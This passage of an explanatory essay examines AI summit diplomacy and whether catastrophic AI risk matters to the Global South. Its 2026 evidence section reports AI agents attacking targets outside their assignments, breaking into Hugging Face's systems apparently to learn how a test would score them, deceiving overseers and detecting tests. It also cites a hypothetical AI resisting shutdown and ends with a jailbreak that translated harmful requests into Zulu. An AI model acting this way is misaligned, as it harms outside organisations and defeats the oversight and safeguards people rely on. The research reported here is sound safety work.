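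Civil society groups objected to the UN's choice of partners. Just after the Dialogue, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a commission on spreading AI's benefits at the AI for Good Global Summit, a separate UN event in Geneva. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's safety online at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear how AI affects them. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights organisation Access Now said that the Dialogue had warned about harms, while the AI for Good summit "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means".

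Coppi's contrast suggests that the charge of corporate capture is fairer for some meetings than for others. Companies gained access even without the language of inclusion. Ten of them joined governments in the statement on safety testing at Bletchley, where the framing was all about danger. But governments had a reason to invite companies there, because only they could open their models for testing. It is harder to justify a commission on spreading benefits that leaves out the people who are supposed to receive them.

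The complaint that the promises bind nobody applies to all four summits. No government broke a legal duty when the thresholds planned at Seoul failed to appear in the Paris text. But the Seoul ministers had promised a specific product by a set date, so outsiders could see that the Paris text lacked it. The New Delhi declaration contains few promises that can be checked this way. A journalist assessing whether it had worked in 2028 might count the countries that use its voluntary platforms, or compare the price of computing power in Nairobi and California.

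### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one in 2028. The Swiss motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors will not have undue influence over it. The Swiss delegate is Fabiola Gianotti, who used to run CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

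Safety is back among the stated aims for the 2027 Geneva summit. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Switzerland, a rich country, has restored the word that India left out, while keeping India's emphasis on benefits for everyone. If American reluctance weakened the New Delhi declaration, the Swiss will face the same choice between a fuller declaration and more signatories.

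The UN is no longer nearly unanimous on AI. On 25 November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), both the United States and the European Union objected to it. The EU had welcomed the UN's scientific panel in February, so European governments were evidently more willing to let the UN study AI than to accept this draft's account of its role in governing AI.

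## Is catastrophic AI risk a concern of the rich world?

India put access ahead of safety at the New Delhi summit, but poorer countries may have their own reasons to fear an AI catastrophe. A flood or a cyberattack usually does more damage in a country with few hospitals, weak courts and no emergency funds. Two groups of researchers start from this fact, but one argues that talk of superintelligence hides the harm AI already does in poorer countries, while the other argues that these countries have special reason to worry about advanced AI.

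### Slow disasters

Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute from about 2021, object to picturing existential risk as a single blow, like an asteroid. The size of a disaster also depends on how many people are exposed to a threat and how vulnerable they are, so damage that builds up slowly can be existential for one population while the rest of humanity carries on. They claim that people in the Global South already face risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that writers on superintelligence predict. They describe three kinds:

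- **Military.** Rich countries build partly autonomous weapons and use them mostly in poorer ones. Singh and Vale cite American and Israeli operations in the Middle East and Africa, and a UN report on autonomous weapons in Libya.
- **Economic.** Companies that had moved call centres to countries such as the Philippines were starting to replace the staff with chatbots. Countries with little social insurance can't support people who lose these jobs.
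- **Environmental.** AI adds to mining and electronic waste. Much of the waste ends up in poorer countries, whose governments have less money to enforce environmental rules.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The weapon in the Libyan report was a Turkish drone that one side in a civil war used against the other, which does not fit well with an account of North against South. The UN's experts also did not say whether it had ever killed anyone without a human operator. The Philippine outsourcing industry grew from about 1.3 million workers in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024, according to its trade association, so the collapse had not happened by then. AI systems have become much more capable since, and those jobs may still disappear.

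"Equivalent magnitude" is an exaggeration if it refers to lives, because extinction would also kill everyone in the Global South. The phrase is easier to defend when applied to a particular community. If toxic waste makes a village uninhabitable, its people may disperse for good, and their way of life then ends whatever happens to everyone else.

Singh and Vale also use one of Bostrom's own definitions to criticize him. His existential catastrophes include "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. They argue that this should cover a world that avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a friendly one, but in doing so causes ecological collapse and misery in poorer countries. However, the definition covers only flaws that can't be remedied. Governments can ban a weapon, clean up a waste dump or pay unemployment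 benefits, and critics campaign against these harms because they can be remedied.

### Six dangers for poorer countries

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, agree with much of what Singh and Vale say about vulnerability. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety, and the paper came out at CIGI, a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that might exist five to ten years later and outperform people at a variety of economically useful tasks. They describe six ways in which such systems could harm the Global South:

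1. **Poverty.** Many poorer countries rely on selling cheap labour, through factories or offshored office work. If AI and robots become cheaper still, companies will bring the work home, export income will fall, and most of the gains will go to countries that own the AI.
2. **War.** Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons let leaders fight without losing soldiers and give small groups abilities that only armies used to have. Armed groups could get them from foreign sponsors or smugglers, as they already do with drones.
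3. **Dictatorship.** AI makes it cheap to watch everyone all the time, and a machine is less likely than a soldier to refuse an order out of conscience. Many of these countries have had repressive governments and still lack independent courts or working data protection laws.
4. **Manipulation.** A system that knows a user well and talks like a friend can change what she believes. Surveys find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer countries, and levels of education are lower.
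5. **Cultural subordination.** Models trained mostly on Western text and feedback would carry Western norms into every office and school that used them.
6. **Mass death.** Developers can't yet guarantee that an AI system pursues the goals they intended. A very capable system with the wrong goal might resist being shut down and gather resources, and in the worst case cause human extinction.

The first five dangers don't require AI to escape anyone's control. A dictator's surveillance system is dangerous because it does what he wants. A reader who thinks rogue superintelligence is science fiction can therefore accept most of the paper, as long as they believe that AI will become much more capable and that powerful people will use it.

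The argument about manipulation is the weakest. Abungu and colleagues cite research linking less education with more belief in scientific misinformation, and infer a similar link between less education and vulnerability to manipulation by AI. But people can trust AI without being gullible, and those who have lived under state propaganda may be harder to fool than one would expect from their schooling. A claim that poorer people are easily led also needs especially good evidence, because colonial officials used the same claim to justify their rule.

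They also think that retraining a model on local data would barely change its underlying values. The language model audits described earlier give some reason for optimism, since just naming a country cut the models' errors about its people's values by more than half. But it is easier for a model to describe Jordanian values accurately than to give advice that respects them.

Poorer governments can do little about these dangers alone. Abungu and colleagues point out that people can get round a national ban on an online service, as many do in China, and that the service may run in data centres abroad. To their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its own country. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, write policies for it, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western states while the technology is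 still under development.

### One method, two priorities

Risk analysts often multiply the chance of a hazard by the number of people exposed to it and by the share of them it would harm. The table illustrates this method with invented numbers for two imaginary countries, one poor and one rich, each with 10 million people.

| Hazard | Chance in a year | People exposed | Share who die | Expected deaths |
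|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses from AI, poor country | 100% | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| AI-assisted attack on hospitals and payments, poor country | 2% | 5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| The same attack, rich country | 2% | 8 million | 1 in 50,000 | 3 |
| Loss of control that kills everyone, either country | 0.002% | 10 million | All | 200 |

The cyberattack shows why vulnerability matters. More people in the rich country depend on the systems under attack, but about 30 times as many people die in the poor country, because its hospitals have no backup power and its families have no savings. Both groups of researchers would accept this reasoning.

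In the last row, vulnerability makes no difference because nobody survives in either country. Poorer countries therefore have as much reason as richer ones to fear extinction, but no more. The vulnerability that Abungu and colleagues describe gives poorer countries more reason to worry about war, repression and cyberattacks. Their concern about extinction rests partly on a separate argument about justice, that people who get few of the benefits of AI would die because of a technology that others built.

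The table uses a one in 50,000 chance of extinction each year. At that chance, extinction and the job losses cause the same number of expected deaths. To rank the job losses higher by this method, Singh and Vale would have to think the chance of extinction was lower. They could also reject the method and argue that governments should deal with harms that are certain before speculative ones.

They have a better reply, which is that a poor country can do more about unemployment than about extinction. Suppose its government can afford only one programme. Unemployment benefits would save 100 of the 200 people who would otherwise die. A diplomatic campaign for safer AI might reduce the chance of extinction by a thousandth of its present level, saving an average of 0.2 lives at home. The government would be right to choose the benefits, even if extinction were a hundred times as likely as in the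 table.

But the campaign protects people everywhere. Among 8 billion people, the same small reduction in risk saves 160 expected lives, more than the benefits do. Each government acting alone has a reason to leave the problem to others, so the coalition that Abungu and colleagues recommend makes more sense than a national campaign. They still have to assume that countries with hardly any AI industry could together influence the companies, and they offer little evidence for this.

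### Does one fear crowd out another?

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. In *A new writing series* (2025), for the Brookings Institution, the policy researcher Okolo similarly wrote that discussions of AI safety had focused too much on speculative existential risks and too little on present harms. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls this the Distraction Argument and counts it among three common arguments against taking existential risk seriously.

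The argument makes an empirical claim, that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, and a moral claim, that this is the wrong trade. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to Nature's editorial, addresses the moral claim with the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The table's last row is an example. The principle doesn't determine how much to spend, but it does rule out dismissing a danger only because it is hypothetical.

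In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 to test whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines and their opening lines on a different topic (AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits), and the fourth read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The third used all three ratings.

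Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, in the first experiment. They would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction. After reading about existential threats, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The University of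 Zurich, where both researchers work, quoted Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, in which frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. But the study didn't test the effect of years of such coverage, and nobody in the Global South took part. It also measured opinions, while Singh and Vale's complaint was about which problems researchers get funding to study. A foundation has to divide its money between the two dangers, even if participants can give both the highest rating.

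Testing that would require checking grant records to see whether funders who took up catastrophic risk cut their spending on present harms or on something else. For governments, the AI summits provide a rough test. The warnings of catastrophe had gone by the New Delhi summit, but its declaration still did not mention data labellers' pay. If talk of catastrophe had been crowding out concern for those workers, they might have received some attention once it stopped.

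### "The extinction pitch"

In September 2026 the website Africa Is a Country published "The extinction pitch" by Richard Seymour, a writer from Northern Ireland. He had apparently published the same essay in Jacobin two days earlier as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. That is roughly 1% a year, or 500 times the figure in the illustrative table.

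Seymour calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Warning that a machine could kill everyone also makes it sound worth an enormous investment. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he argues that a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers who speak of a model's goal are describing a regularity in its output, and the warnings mistakenly treat that regularity as a cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

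But a machine can do harm without wanting anything, as when a badly wired thermostat starts a fire. An organisation that finds an AI agent in its computers has the same problem whether or not the agent wanted to be there. Seymour's objection would be stronger if AI systems never took intermediate steps that nobody had asked for, such as getting round a restriction to finish a task. Testers can observe whether systems take such steps without settling what a goal is.

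Other critics blame the companies more directly. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, argues that Anthropic's reasoning is circular and unfalsifiable: AI might kill us, so the careful company must build it first. She notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. She would rather people worried about cybersecurity and privacy.

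In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". He adds that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

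The survey is good evidence against a corporate plot, but it provides little evidence about whether the fear is confined to rich countries. Okolo reports that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences. If they made up the same share of the survey's 1,580 respondents, fewer than one would have been African. Alexander's point about company heads makes advertising an unlikely motive, but it also exposes them to the debunking argument, since they expected disaster before there was much to observe.

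The wording of the survey question may matter more in the Global South than its designers expected. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Many peoples have already lost control of their own future to a more powerful group, and they feared that loss before there was any theory of superintelligence.

The left doesn't agree on this either. A day after publishing Seymour's essay, Jacobin ran Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which argues that AI poses real dangers and that dismissing them as hype is a mistake. Phillips wants unions and state regulation to confront these dangers together.

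### The evidence from 2026

Measurements by outsiders are better evidence of danger than AI companies' warnings. Several measurements from 2026 support Abungu and colleagues' expectation that AI would become much more capable and autonomous.

METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months after Sonnet. METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves Opus 4.5 at more than four hours. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said its tasks could not reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

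Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found similarly fast progress in cybersecurity. The institute later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

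In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. METR examined one of these incidents, the July attack on Hugging Face, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. The attack fits a warning that Abungu and colleagues gave in a 2024 paper, where they mentioned an AI system that won a game by exploiting glitches and said that more capable systems might do the same on a larger scale.

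The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) gives the broadest review of the research. More than 100 experts contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries, including Brazil, India and Kenya. They reported that models were getting better at working without supervision and more often detected when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. But they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently, and reported wide disagreement about whether later systems would acquire them.

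Other results from 2026 are less alarming. One of the main fears is that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (2026) reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, some with access to language models and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may not apply to the models of late 2026, but it shows that a model's high scores on written biology tests don't automatically give its users laboratory skill.

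In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Tests with clear right answers may therefore overstate what AI can do in work whose quality people have to judge.

Most of this evidence concerns harms far less severe than extinction. An agent that can work alone for many hours and break into computers could disable a hospital network or a mobile payment system without being superintelligent. The first two lines of the table's cyberattack example suggest where such an attack would kill the most people. A poor country's ministry with two security specialists has good reason to care about AISI's results, even if it ignores every forecast of doom.

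Extinction would require much more. An AI system would have to keep pursuing a harmful goal after people had noticed, survive their attempts to shut it down, and acquire some means of killing people everywhere, including those who live far from any computer. The incidents of 2026 are evidence only for an early part of this sequence. Agents did things their developers had not authorised, and some that Olson mentions deceived their overseers, but the companies found the agents and stopped them. The year's results should therefore raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk of serious harm considerably, and the estimate for extinction much less.

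### AI safety in the Global Majority

Views on catastrophic risk don't divide by continent. A Northern Irish writer argued against the concern in an African magazine, and an African researcher defended it at a Canadian think tank. Africa Is a Country has also published African writers with more immediate concerns. In July 2026 Awonusi Ayomide Jesudamilare warned that the electricity deals behind Africa's new data centres could create private islands of reliable power inside weak public grids. The same month Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke examined stories about AI in Africa, from hopes of leapfrogging to fears of a new extraction economy.

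The language of existential risk is a practical problem for researchers who want African governments to prepare for catastrophe. Abungu and colleagues admit that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up most of those governments' attention. Officials dealing with these problems won't give much time to someone who starts by talking about the end of the world. Abungu and colleagues mostly avoid the phrase "existential risk" in their paper and put mass death last of the six dangers they list. When they discuss extinction, they appeal to the care for future generations in the traditions of many communities in the Global South rather than to Bostrom's hope of technological maturity.

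*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure anywhere, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Nearer harms do raise their concern. None of these obstacles is specific to poor countries, so if the message failed in Lagos, that wouldn't show that the danger is a Western idea.

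Okolo wants to widen the meaning of AI safety. Her Brookings series, published in February 2025, commissioned researchers to write about Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Oceania and the Caribbean. They differ about what safety should include:

- Grace Chege, of ILINA, wrote about what freely available AI models mean for technical safety research in Africa, and about the risk of depending on the companies that release them.
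- Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon wanted Southeast Asia to take a larger part in global work on AI safety, partly by testing models in the region's languages.
- Ben Kereopa-Yorke argued that discussions of AI safety in Oceania rest on colonial misconceptions, because they put growth and control before sustainability and sovereignty.

Okolo criticises the tests developers use. Popular ones require knowledge of American law, politics and history, and companies advertise their models' scores on the American bar exam. She proposes adding the West African school-leaving exam, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. These would show whether a model is useful and accurate in those countries. They would complement tests for catastrophic risk but not replace them, because a model could pass all three and still deceive the people supervising it.

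The institutions are new and small. Okolo mentions ILINA, AI Safety Cape Town, AI Safety Asia and AI Safety Colombia, most of which do research and run courses or fellowships. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, the first in the Global Majority. Africa still had none later that year, when *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* called for one. The Global Center on AI Governance, which objects to the idea of a "singular trajectory" toward AGI, published the paper, and Abungu co-wrote it. Even if they disagreed about AGI, they agreed that Africa needed people who could test AI systems and respond when something went wrong.

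Some faults in AI systems matter to both sides of this debate. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, and gave them to GPT-4. By trying several such languages, they got usable answers 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. OpenAI had trained the model's safeguards mostly on the languages of its largest markets. As a result, Zulu speakers had a less safe product, and anyone with a translation program could get around the safeguards.
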